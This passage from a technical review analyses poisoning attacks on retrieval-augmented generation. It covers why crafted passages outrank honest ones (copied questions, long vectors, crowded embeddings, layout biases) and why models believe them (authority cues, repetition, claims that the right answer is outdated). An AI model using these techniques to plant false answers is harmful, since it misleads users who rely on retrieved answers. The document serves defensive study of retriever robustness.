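The honest additions had the same advantage as the attacker's passages, since both were written for the question and opened with it. If neither side had any other advantage, five crafted passages among ten would fill half of the places on average, and five among 35 would fill 14%. The measured shares were close to this, at 48% and 19%. They were 50% and 18% on HotpotQA, and somewhat higher on MS MARCO, at 57% and 27%. Most of a crafted passage's advantage therefore comes from being written for the question, and that advantage largely disappears when honest passages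 are written for the question too. By the same arithmetic, a single crafted passage would reach the top five 83% of the time against five such honest passages, and 16% of the time against thirty.

Few real corpora contain thirty pages that open with the exact question. Help pages and question-and-answer sites come closest. Honest text may also rank higher when the query is short, because many documents can fully match two or three words. That could be why Sung and colleagues' single document missed the top ten for 11% of NFCorpus queries, even though it contained the whole query.

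### Questions that few pages answer

When almost nobody has written about a question, the fifth-best honest passage scores low and the attacker needs much less skill. In the toy example, a passage with equal weights fails when that honest passage scores 0.80 but succeeds when it scores 0.70. The BBC reporter's invented hot dog contest is an extreme case.

The experimental evidence on thinly covered questions is indirect. HotpotQA's questions often concern particular people, films or places, and Zou and colleagues' payloads ranked high there even without the question text. The version of AuthChain that relied on authority reached the top five for 99% of HotpotQA questions, against 65% to 68% on the other two datasets. Thin coverage would explain these results, but so might the wording of the questions. HotpotQA questions tend to name the people and things they ask about, so a payload about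 the answer is likely to repeat much of the question. A test that sorted questions by the strength of their best honest passages could separate the two explanations.

### Rephrased questions

Users may word the question differently from the way the attacker expected. In the toy example, suppose the user's wording has a cosine of 0.95 with the expected wording and differs from it in a direction unrelated to the payload. The crafted passage's score is then multiplied by 0.95. A passage with a = 2 and b = 1 falls from 0.89 to 0.85 and still beats an honest score of 0.80, but one with a = 1.5 and the same b falls from 0.83 to 0.79 and no longer does. Crafted passages with the smallest lead lose it first, though the honest scores will also shift when the wording changes.

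Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question five times. The share of crafted passages among the top five retrieved fell from 96% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 70% on MS MARCO. It stayed at 100% on HotpotQA, perhaps because a reworded question still has to name the same people and works. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, the same attack succeeded 62% of the time with reworded questions.

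Qian asked three reworded versions of each question and counted an attack as persistent only if the model endorsed the target answer every time. Of the attacks that worked on the original wording, 32.3% failed this test. Qian examined 200 of the failures by hand and attributed 43.5% of them to changes in what the retriever returned. In most of the rest, the model hedged or relied on an honest passage instead. So about 14% of the original successes were lost at the retrieval step.

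Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in *Confundo*. With one crafted passage per question, the four earlier attacks they tested, including PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, lost another 40% to 50% of their success when users reworded the questions. Their own attack, which they trained on several wordings of each question, lost 7%. These figures measure overall success, so they do not show how much of the loss came from retrieval. They also conflict with *One Shot Dominance*, in which rewording lowered AuthChain's success by at most six points with any of six models.

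Document splitting may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues' system cut documents into chunks of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which it indexed separately. AuthChain's passages averaged 115 words in their tests, probably too long for one chunk in many cases. A split can put the text that matches the question in one chunk and the false answer in another. The matching chunk may then rank high while the chunk with the false answer never reaches the top-k. Even with the expected wording, AuthChain succeeded on only 54% of Hu and colleagues' questions about Harry Potter with the Llama3-8b model. Confundo, which they trained so that at least one half of a split passage would still work, succeeded on 88%.

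## Which retriever properties help or hinder a crafted passage

Much of the evidence on crafted passages comes from one retriever, Contriever. Qian used it for SilentRetrieval, and *One Shot Dominance* also used it in its tests. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) attacked nine publicly available dense retrievers and found Contriever unusually vulnerable, so results on Contriever may overstate the danger to other systems.

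Retrievers differ greatly in how easily a crafted passage can rank for many questions the attacker has never seen, but they differ much less when the passage targets one known question.

### Long vectors

The dot product rewards a passage for having a long vector. If the question's vector has length 1, then

q · p = ‖p‖ × cos(q, p)

Suppose the question and the best honest passage have embeddings of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, while a crafted passage has an embedding of length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with the question. The dot products are 0.8 for the honest passage and 1.0 for the crafted one, so the crafted passage ranks first. Under cosine similarity, which ignores length, it loses by 0.5 to 0.8. With dot-product ranking, a crafted passage with a positive cosine c beats an honest score of s when its length exceeds s/c, so a weaker match needs a longer vector. A passage with a cosine of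 zero or less gains nothing from length.

Researchers call this norm inflation, because a vector's length is called its norm. An attacker who adds text can control the length only through the choice of words. Contriever averages the vectors of a passage's tokens, and the average is longer when those vectors point the same way. Two vectors of length 1 have an average of length 1 if they are identical, but about 0.71 if they are perpendicular. Repetitive text might therefore get a longer vector than varied prose, although the encoder also adjusts each token's vector to the surrounding text.

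Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, uses white-box access to the retriever. Each passage opens with a fixed statement that the attacker wants to spread, and an optimiser repeatedly replaces the words after it to raise the passage's score with the question. The added words are usually nonsense. On Contriever, the statement followed by copies of the question scored 1.41 on average, while GASLITE's passages scored 3.45 and had much longer vectors than honest passages. Across the dot-product retrievers, GASLITE did better on those where its passages had longer vectors.

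Some dot-product retrievers let a crafted passage gain little from a very long vector. On ANCE, GASLITE's passages scored 719, only 3% more than the 698 for a statement unrelated to the question. Ben-Tov and Sharif don't explain why some of these models allow very long vectors and others don't.

The researchers also tested a filter that discards any passage whose vector is longer than any legitimate passage's. Without the filter, a single GASLITE passage could reach the top ten for every unseen question about a chosen topic on the Contriever models. They then changed the attack to keep its vectors short enough to pass the filter. On the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, ten of these passages reached the top ten for only 9.6% of such questions, so most of the earlier success there depended on vector length.

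An operator can remove the advantage a crafted passage gets from having a longer vector by scaling every vector to length 1. This may also change the ranking of honest passages if the retriever learned to use length as a sign of relevance.

### One known question

Cosine similarity does not protect a known question from a white-box attacker. Ben-Tov and Sharif added one crafted passage for each of about 50 MS MARCO questions to the full corpus of 8.8 million passages. The table gives the share of questions for which the crafted passage reached the top ten.

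| Retriever | Scoring rule | Statement plus copied question | Earlier optimiser | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | Cosine | 59% | 35% | 100% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 57% | 27% | 100% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Contriever | Dot product | 96% | 49% | 100% |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | Dot product | 59% | 73% | 100% |
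| ANCE | Dot product | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 45% | 98% | 100% |

GASLITE's passages ranked first for every question on all nine retrievers. They also reached the top ten every time on three newer retrievers, including the smallest Qwen3 model.

An attacker can copy the question without access to the retriever, and the scoring rule made almost no difference to this method's success. The average success rate was 55% on the cosine retrievers and 58% on the dot-product ones, both lower than in most of the single-passage tests described earlier. The statements here were toxic remarks unrelated to the questions, so they probably reduced the passage's similarity to the question more than an on-topic false answer would.

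A retriever's training data may affect how vulnerable it is. Copied questions reached the top ten 96% of the time on the original Contriever, which was not trained on MS MARCO, and 59% of the time on the version that was. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers are more vulnerable on kinds of questions that were not in their training data. If they are right, a company that uses a general-purpose retriever on its own specialised documents may be more vulnerable than benchmark results imply.

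A low success rate can reflect a weak attack rather than a strong retriever. The earlier optimiser uses HotFlip, a standard method that estimates which token replacements will raise the score most. Its passages reached the top ten for 27% of questions on GTR-T5. Its main problem was that it chose tokens that changed when converted to text and back, so the retriever received a different passage from the one the optimiser had scored. Anyone who had tested GTR-T5 with only this attack would have thought it fairly safe.

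### Crowded vectors

Some encoders place nearly all texts in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have similar vectors. If 768-dimensional vectors were spread evenly in all directions, two random ones would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The average cosine between the questions and Ben-Tov and Sharif's unrelated statements was 0.02 in MiniLM and 0.69 in E5.

A simple model shows why a cone might help an attacker. Suppose each text's vector mixes a direction m, common to all texts, with a direction w of its own that is perpendicular to m:

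v = √ρ·m + √(1 − ρ)·w

Two unrelated texts then have a cosine of ρ. An honest passage whose own direction has a cosine of r with the question's own direction scores

ρ + (1 − ρ)·r

A crafted passage that lies exactly along m has a cosine of √ρ with every question. It outranks the honest passage whenever

r < √ρ / (1 + √ρ)

When ρ = 0.02, the central passage outranks only honest passages with r below 0.12, which are barely related to the question. When ρ = 0.69, it outranks all honest passages with r below 0.45. So if embeddings lie in a narrow cone, one central passage can outrank moderately relevant text for any question.

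The cone matters less when the attacker knows the question, because the attacker can match the question's own direction. A higher r gives a higher score whatever ρ is. If every passage contains the usual amount of m, the passages rank in order of r, as they would without the cone.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, found almost no honest vectors near the centre and placed their own there. When they added about one vector per hundred honest ones, the added vectors appeared in roughly 30% of top-ten results. Placing them at the centres of clusters of honest vectors instead raised the figure to roughly 80%. But their attacker writes vectors straight into the database, for instance by publishing a dataset with ready-made vectors. An attacker who can only add text has to find words that the encoder will place in those positions.

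That may not be a great obstacle with white-box access. Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how often the ideal central vectors would reach the top ten, and the text GASLITE produced came close to that rate on every retriever. They also found that attacks tended to succeed more often on cosine retrievers with a higher average cosine similarity between random texts. E5 was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM. With only five cosine retrievers among the nine, they present the link as a correlation and leave its cause to later work.

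*MemPoison* (2026) found the same pattern as *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) in AI agents that store notes from past conversations and search them later. It measured crowding on 5,000 random pairs of texts and compared it with how easy it was to plant notes that a trigger phrase would retrieve. More crowded encoders were easier to attack, with E5 the most vulnerable and aMPNet the least.

### One topic or any question

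Ben-Tov and Sharif found that an attack gets harder as the questions it targets become more varied. When the attacker had a sample of questions about one topic, such as Harry Potter, ten passages reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions on that topic, on six of the nine retrievers. When the questions could be about anything, even 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of them on most retrievers, and a single passage did so for 0%.

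Topic-level attacks can work on a corpus the attacker has never seen. The researchers took ten passages optimised on MS MARCO questions about Harry Potter, put them into a copy of the seven novels, and searched it with OpenWebUI, a chat application that uses MiniLM by default. At least one crafted passage reached the top three for 65% of 20 new questions, although the application had cut the books into chunks and often merged a crafted passage with ordinary text. Without the optimised words, the planted statement reached the top three for 5% of the questions.

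### Eight newer retrievers

Most of the retrievers that now lead the benchmarks use large language models as their encoders. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, April 2026) compares six of these with two older designs, Contriever and BGE-M3. Three of the six (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) are general-purpose. The other three (ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed) were trained for questions where finding the right document takes reasoning.

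For each dataset, the researchers sorted the training questions into 50 groups of similar questions and used HotFlip, with white-box access, to write one short passage per group. They added the 50 passages to the full corpus, then asked questions they had not used in the optimisation. An attack succeeded if any of the 50 passages reached the top 20.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
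|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Of the eight retrievers, only Contriever used the dot product, and Li and colleagues attribute much of its weakness to norm inflation. Vector length can't explain the differences among the other seven, because they all use cosine similarity, which ignores it.

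Training a retriever for reasoning did not reliably make it safer. ReasonIR was among the hardest to attack, but DIVER and ReasonEmbed were both more vulnerable than the general-purpose Qwen3 on all three datasets. Good performance on ordinary questions did not predict safety either. Linq and GTE had similar retrieval quality on HotpotQA, scoring 76.4 and 73.0 out of 100, but the attack succeeded 43.8% of the time on Linq and never on GTE.

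Within the Qwen3 family, larger models generally resisted the attack better. On HotpotQA, attack success fell from 25.1% with the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 11.0% with the 8-billion one. MS MARCO showed a similar trend, but on Natural Questions the middle-sized model resisted slightly better than the largest. Size predicts resistance poorly across families, since Linq has 7 billion parameters and was much easier to attack on HotpotQA than the smallest Qwen3.

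The researchers also looked for a link between the attack's success and how crowded a retriever's embeddings are, measured by the average cosine between random passages. They left out Contriever because vector length would distort the comparison. On MS MARCO, the correlation was 0.91 across seven retrievers. Four of them had success rates below 1%, so the other three largely determine the result. The paper does not report a comparable link for the other two datasets.

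A link this strong could still be a side effect of something else in the training. Li and colleagues tried to test this by retraining the smallest Qwen3 retriever to spread its vectors out. On a set of financial questions, the average cosine between texts fell from 0.801 to 0.139, with no loss of retrieval quality. The retrained version was no better at handling misspelled or reworded questions, although that weakness had also seemed linked to crowding. The researchers did not repeat the poisoning attack on it, so it is unknown whether spreading the vectors would have made it less vulnerable to poisoning.

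GTE's perfect record is also unexplained. Unlike most of the others, GTE lets each word's representation draw on the words after it as well as those before it. When Li and colleagues changed a small Qwen3 model to work this way, it became no more stable under reworded questions, and again they did not test poisoning. GTE's developers have not published enough about its training to determine the cause.

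### Many unseen questions are not one known question

None of these figures measures how likely a retriever is to return a passage written for one known question. Li and colleagues' 50 passages had to be retrieved for thousands of questions that the attacker had never seen. The passages also contained only fragments of words in several languages, with no false answer, and were not given to a language model.

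Both research groups attacked the smallest Qwen3 retriever, and their results show how much the attacker's aim matters. Li and colleagues' 50 passages reached the top twenty for 25.1% of unseen HotpotQA questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif's single passages reached the top ten for every known question they tried. The aim may not account for the whole gap, because GASLITE is a stronger optimiser than HotFlip and the datasets differ. An operator who picked this retriever for its low score in the first test would still have no protection against the second attack.

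The same caution applies to GTE. Ben-Tov and Sharif achieved 100% on GTE-ModernBERT, which is a different and much smaller retriever than the GTE model that scored 0%. Neither group attacked the larger model with one passage for one known question, and a passage that copies the question might well rank high on it.

Li and colleagues tested retrievers with altered questions. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered retrieval quality on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%, while misspelling a word lowered it by about 42% for Contriever and only 6% to 12% for the three newer general-purpose models. These tests measured retrieval of honest passages, but a retriever that tolerates spelling mistakes should also keep finding a crafted passage when the user mistypes the target question, so this robustness could help attackers as well as users.

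### Why some crafted passages work on other retrievers

An attacker who can't inspect a system's retriever may optimise a passage against another one and hope that it transfers. Two sets of results seem to conflict on whether this works. Li and colleagues added the passages optimised for each of their eight retrievers to the corpora of the other seven. In every pairing and on every dataset, even with Contriever, which had been easy to attack directly, fewer than 1% of questions had a crafted passage in the top twenty.

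Qian optimised passages against Contriever and then ran the same corpus through five other retrievers, two of them commercial products.

| Retriever searched | Reached the top ten | Questions given the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever (used for optimisation) | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
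| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |

The cutoffs can't explain the difference, because reaching the top ten is harder than reaching the top twenty. Qian's corpus was smaller than the other study's corpora, but corpus size had only a modest effect on SilentRetrieval.

The passages differ far more. Each of Qian's was written for one known question, started as an honest passage that ranked first for it, and had to stay readable. Most retrievers have learned to match a question with readable text on its subject, so this part of the match should still work with a different retriever. Li and colleagues' passages were strings of fragments with no subject a reader would recognise. They exploited how one particular encoder responds to unusual input, and another encoder places the same fragments elsewhere.

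Some of the transfer may therefore not come from optimisation. Qian did not report how the starting passage with an unoptimised false sentence ranked on the five other retrievers. On Contriever, optimisation more than doubled the top-ten rate, so the optimised passages probably kept some of their advantage on the other retrievers, but how much is unknown. Testing the passages that began from random text on those retrievers would help to isolate the effect of optimisation, because their ranking depends much more on it.

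Li and colleagues also left out a stronger form of transfer, which they regard as an open threat, in which the attacker trains a model to imitate the target retriever and then optimises against the imitation. An attacker targeting a single known question may not need this, because copying the question works to some degree on every retriever in Ben-Tov and Sharif's table. A secret or unusual retriever protects well against optimised nonsense text, but much less against readable text on the right subject.

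### One vector per token

ColBERT, a design that researchers call late interaction, keeps a separate vector for every token instead of one for the whole passage. For each token of the question, it finds the most similar token in the passage, then adds up these best matches:

S(Q, T) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · tⱼ)

If an exact match scores 1, a crafted passage that repeats the airplane-mode question scores 3.0 on the three words "calls", "airplane" and "mode". Wikipedia's paragraph contains "airplane" and "mode" but uses "telephony" instead of "calls", which might score 0.7, for a total of 2.7.

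In ColBERT, adding a false answer after the copied question has almost no effect on the passage's score, because the score uses each query token's maximum similarity to any passage token, and extra tokens can't lower a maximum. The false answer could still shift the copied question's token vectors a little, since they depend somewhat on the surrounding text. In a single-vector retriever, the false answer can weaken the match. On this reasoning, late interaction should make a passage that combines the question with a false answer easier to get retrieved.

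The only direct poisoning result points slightly the other way. SilentRetrieval's passages reached the top ten less often on ColBERTv2 (61.4%) than on three of the four other unseen retrievers, and Qian describes the design as more resilient. However, those passages were optimised for Contriever's single vector and did not copy the question. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked ColBERT. A fair test would add one passage per question, written for ColBERT's scoring.

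### Shared words

BM25 has no embedding vectors for an attacker to crowd or lengthen, and HotFlip can't be used on it because it has no learned parameters. But an attacker can still easily target it by including the whole question in the passage, which then matches every word of the question. Few legitimate passages do.

BM25's formula also limits what the attacker can gain or lose by adding text. For each word that question and passage share, it multiplies the word's rarity by

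f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The operator chooses k₁ and b. With k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the values in Li and colleagues' comparison, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length counts as 1. A second occurrence raises the count to 1.31, but no amount of repetition can raise it above 1.9, so nothing like norm inflation is possible.

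Extra length also lowers a passage's score only slightly. If a payload doubles the length of an average-length passage, each matching word that occurs once still contributes 84% of its original score. The attacker can therefore include a long false explanation if the passage also contains the question's words.

A lexical attack is vulnerable because it depends on exact wording. If a user asks about "flight mode" instead of "airplane mode", a crafted passage that uses only "airplane mode" loses the match on "airplane", which is probably one of the rarer words. A legitimate article that mentions both names matches either wording.

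None of the researchers discussed here has measured single-passage poisoning on BM25 alone. The nearest evidence comes from hybrid systems that combine BM25 with vectors. Sung and colleagues' copied queries usually reached the top ten on such a system. SilentRetrieval's passages were not written to share the question's words, and their rate fell from 84.6% to 79.2% when Qian added BM25 to Contriever.

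### Short, early and literal

Dense retrievers also respond to features of a text unrelated to whether it answers the question. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured four such biases. They took facts from annotated Wikipedia articles, turned each into a question, and built pairs of documents that differed in only one respect. Each comparison used 250 questions.

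The retrievers scored a sentence with the answer higher when it stood alone than when the rest of its article followed. They scored documents higher when the answer came at the start than at the end. Documents that repeated the name in the question also scored higher, as did documents that used the same form of the name. For a question about "the US", a passage with "US" would tend to outscore one with "United States".

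These preferences were consistent and fairly large. For the retriever Dragon+, matching the short form of a name produced a t-statistic of 16.6, well above the significance threshold of about 2. The test used 250 pairs, so the average gain in score was about as large as the typical variation between pairs.

The preference for short texts probably comes from unrelated text diluting the match, as in the toy example with a payload. Fayyaz and colleagues call this a pollution effect. Other researchers have traced the preference for early text to retriever training.

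Without any optimisation, a crafted passage can be short, put the matching text first, repeat the subject's name and spell it as the user does. This may be part of why opening with the question works so well.

Fayyaz and colleagues tested several retriever biases together. One document named the subject three times but lacked the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Eight retrievers preferred the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. When they added a false answer to the first document, five of the six retrievers tested preferred it every time, and the sixth preferred it in 98.8% of pairs.

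The comparison heavily favours the biased document, because few real passages surround their answer with sentences from a different article. The researchers also compared two documents at a time instead of searching a corpus. Their results show that poor layout can make a genuine page score lower than a crafted one, but not how often that happens.

ColBERT and ReasonIR did best in the first combined test, but their results, 7.6% and 8.0%, were still very poor. ReasonIR was also one of the two hardest retrievers to attack in Li and colleagues' study. Resistance to optimised fragments evidently doesn't protect a retriever against simple, readable text with the right surface features, which is closer to what someone attacking a single question would write.

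### Pages stored as images

Some systems store screenshots of document pages because extracting only the text loses charts, tables and layout. An image encoder turns each page into vectors, and a model that can read images writes the answer. *One Pic Is All It Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2026) showed that one added image can poison such a system.

Images give a white-box attacker finer control than text. An optimiser can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount and measure the effect on the score, but it can only keep a word or replace it with another. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe this restriction as the main difficulty in attacking text encoders.

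Shereen and colleagues tested two attacks. In the targeted attack, the image is meant to make the system give false information in reply to one question or a group of questions. In the universal attack, it is meant to be retrieved for any question and to stop the system from giving useful answers. Both worked when the attacker could see inside the models. When the attacker could not, and had to ask a generative model to produce the image, the systems resisted the universal attack but remained vulnerable to the targeted one.

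## Why a model may believe one passage against several others

Once a crafted passage reaches the context, its target answer may conflict with one or two other passages that give the right answer, and with what the model learned in training. A bare false claim is often not enough to make the model give the target answer. But some ways of writing the passage succeeded most of the time in plain RAG, at least in the first published tests.

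### Repeated answers

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured how much repetition affects a model's answer. They gave 13 models two conflicting tables about an invented person, building or event, then asked a question with two possible answers. Because the facts were invented, no model could have learned them in training. Each table named its source, and they recorded how much the sources changed the probability of each answer.

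When a government agency and a social media user each supplied one table, most models favoured the agency. When two social media users each supplied the same table, all 13 models favoured the social media answer, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. Two further tests separated the number of sources from the amount of repeated text. Showing the table once with both users' names on it shifted the preference by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the agency. Showing it twice under one user's name shifted the preference by 30 points, although this added no new source.

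Most of the effect therefore came from repeated text rather than agreement between sources, so honest pages that copy each other may count against a crafted passage almost as much as independent pages do. The models in this test read tables instead of prose and had to pick an answer immediately, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real RAG system.

As noted earlier, the top five passages may include only one that supports the right answer, so a crafted passage often isn't outnumbered.

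### What the model already knows

A model's own knowledge only partly protects it from false passages. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 with only false context on questions they could answer without retrieval. GPT-4o abandoned its right answer in 56.8% of cases and LLaMA-3.1 in 56.3%. The rates were similar even though GPT-4o had known more of the answers.

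These models had no genuine passage to support what they had learned in training. A single crafted passage usually has to overcome both the model's learned knowledge and some genuine text.

### AuthChain

AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (Findings of EMNLP 2025), is designed to overcome both. GPT-4 writes the passage in three stages. It first identifies the kind of answer needed and lists the people, things and relationships in the question. Next, it writes a short text that gives the target answer and covers everything on the list. GPT-4 then checks the text using a second prompt and requests changes if anything is missing, which took 1.3 rounds on average. Finally, it adds a sentence in which a suitable institution endorses the target answer, with a recent date.

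A crafted passage that covers the whole question should be more likely to be believed, because honest evidence is often scattered across passages. On a HotpotQA question, one honest passage may identify a person and another may give the fact about them, while the crafted passage covers both steps.

In the paper's example, the question is which French ace flew the aeroplane L'Oiseau Blanc. The right answer is Charles Nungesser, and the attacker's target answer is Georges Guynemer. The endorsement in the crafted passage is a prediction that an aviation federation will confirm Guynemer's flight in 2025, so it is weak evidence even when taken at face value.

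The experiments targeted 100 questions from each dataset, using Contriever and six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and DeepSeek-V3. An attack counted as a success if the response contained the target answer. The table averages overall success across the six models.

| Single passage added | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG passage | 59.5% | 44.8% | 56.2% |
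| AuthChain, evidence part only | 72.5% | 56.7% | 61.8% |
| AuthChain, authority part only | 77.3% | 58.0% | 55.2% |
| Full AuthChain passage | 87.0% | 81.5% | 77.8% |

The full AuthChain passage succeeded on 74% to 90% of questions in each of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was with GPT-4o on MS MARCO, where a PoisonedRAG passage succeeded on 25% of questions and an AuthChain passage on 84%.

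The authority part did worse than the full passage on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, largely because the retriever often missed it. Dividing overall success by the retrieval rate gives the authority part an adoption rate of about 85% on both datasets, compared with about 65% for the evidence part. This suggests that the authority part is more persuasive and that the evidence part helps more with retrieval.

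The division is only rough, however. Llama3-70B gave the target answer to 69% of MS MARCO questions, but the authority passage reached the top five for only 68%, so at least one of those answers came without the passage in the context. The passage may also have reached the model mainly on questions where it had little competition from genuine passages.

### When the model knows the answer

A further test in *One Shot Dominance* removed some of these uncertainties. The researchers started with 600 HotpotQA questions and kept 118 that GPT-3.5 answered correctly without retrieval. They replaced the right answer in honest documents with a false one, then made a second version of each altered document with authority cues added. They mixed in honest documents until these made up half, two thirds or three quarters of the total. Each cell gives the success rate of the bare false claim, then the rate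 with authority cues.

| Share of documents that were correct | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 37.6% → 71.7% | 41.1% → 55.4% | 17.9% → 55.5% |
| 2/3 | 14.5% → 52.1% | 16.2% → 40.2% | 7.6% → 43.5% |
| 3/4 | 7.6% → 47.0% | 16.8% → 42.9% | 2.5% → 46.1% |

With three quarters of the documents correct, GPT-4o adopted the false claim in 2.5% of cases (about three questions) when it was stated on its own, and in 46.1% (about 54 questions) when it came with authority cues. Correct documents also had less effect when the cues were present. Raising their share from two thirds to three quarters did not lower the attack's success rate with GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

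The institution and the date may not fully explain why the model adopts the false answer. The sentence that names them also repeats that answer and as many of the question's key terms as will fit. Either kind of repetition could raise adoption, especially since Schuster and colleagues found that repetition has a strong effect. A fair control would add a sentence that repeats the answer and the key terms without naming an institution or date, but the paper does not include one.

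Schuster and colleagues isolated the effect of the source by giving models equally plausible competing tables and measuring how the answer changed when they added source names. All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A claimed source therefore influences models, but in that study a second copy of the rival table outweighed it. AuthChain's cues were much more effective against a majority, so something besides the institution's name probably contributed.

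A companion test used the evidence part of AuthChain to support true answers. The researchers rewrote 323 honest documents to cover every element of the question, then tested both versions alongside false documents written by GPT-4. When three quarters of the documents were false, GPT-4o answered correctly 79.7% of the time with the original honest documents and 88.2% with the rewritten ones. GPT-3.5 improved from 60.7% to 75.7%. Complete coverage evidently helps true passages too, so honest publishers can also use it.

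The two tests also show that true claims hold up better than false ones when outnumbered. GPT-4o still gave the right answer about 80% of the time when honest documents were outnumbered three to one, while bare false claims outnumbered by the same ratio determined the answer only 2.5% of the time. The tests used different questions, so the gap is not an exact measure of this advantage, but the model's own knowledge probably explains much of it.

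### Reworded questions and earlier conversation

Rewording the question did little to reduce AuthChain's success rate in *One Shot Dominance*, unlike in Hu and colleagues' later tests. Averaged over the six models, the rate rose by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and fell by 3.0 on MS MARCO and 2.3 on Natural Questions.

Conversation history reduced success far more. The researchers had a language model write three rounds of related dialogue, placed them before the target question, and tested GPT-3.5.

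| Single passage added | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain, question alone | 90% | 74% | 74% |
| AuthChain, after conversation | 61% | 54% | 57% |
| PoisonedRAG, question alone | 69% | 47% | 54% |
| PoisonedRAG, after conversation | 27% | 16% | 24% |

The researchers suggest that the dialogue may have contained support for the right answer. This is plausible, since a language model that knew the answer could easily have written it into the dialogue, repeating the truth once more. They tested only GPT-3.5, and because they reported only overall success, some of the loss may come from retrieval. A real user's earlier questions could also contain less helpful information than a dialogue written to lead up to the target question.

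### Calling the right answer outdated

In CorruptRAG, an attack that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the crafted passage opens with the target question, names the right answer but calls it outdated, and says the latest data confirm the target answer. The attacker has to know the right answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. One version fills in a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the passage in more natural prose and checks that it still produces the target answer.

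With one passage per question, both versions succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across three datasets and four GPT models. Single PoisonedRAG passages, written without access to the retriever, succeeded on 52% to 83%. The retriever returned nearly all the passages from both attacks, so the difference comes from how often the models gave the attacker's answer once the passage was retrieved.

The researchers then added five passages with the right answer for each question and let the system retrieve ten passages instead of five. The table gives success rates with GPT-4o-mini before and after these changes.

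| Single passage added | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 69% → 14% | 83% → 1% | 69% → 17% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 97% → 80% | 98% → 74% | 92% → 72% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 95% → 81% | 97% → 74% | 96% → 77% |

A bare claim almost disappeared among the honest passages, while the claimed correction usually survived.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a claimed update can cancel a majority. Suppose a careful reader starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the right answer, and each honest passage triples them. After three honest passages, the odds are

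4 × 3³ = 108 to 1

A lone false passage would need to be very convincing to outweigh several that agree on another answer, but less so if it claims that the answer changed recently. Older pages and the model's own memory would give the old answer whether or not the change had happened, so they no longer count against the claim. Its plausibility then depends on how often answers of this kind change. If one in ten has changed recently, the odds against the claim are only 9 to 1, however many older pages there are. A page written after the supposed change that still gave the old answer would count against the claim, but a simple prompt may omit the dates needed to identify it.

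Nobody has shown that language models weigh evidence the way this reader does, but tests of different wordings fit the idea that explaining away the right answer helps a passage succeed. Zhao and colleagues varied how their passage treated the right answer and whether it invented a reason for the change, such as a revised record. These are overall success rates on 100 Natural Questions items with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

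| Treatment of the right answer | No reason given | Invented reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 55% | 60% |
| Denied | 64% | 73% |
| Acknowledged as the earlier answer | 65% | 82% |

The invented reason added 17 points when the passage acknowledged the right answer and 5 when the passage left it out. With the reason included, acknowledging the right answer worked better than leaving it out on 24 questions and worse on two. The gap between acknowledging and denying the right answer is less certain (p = 0.078).

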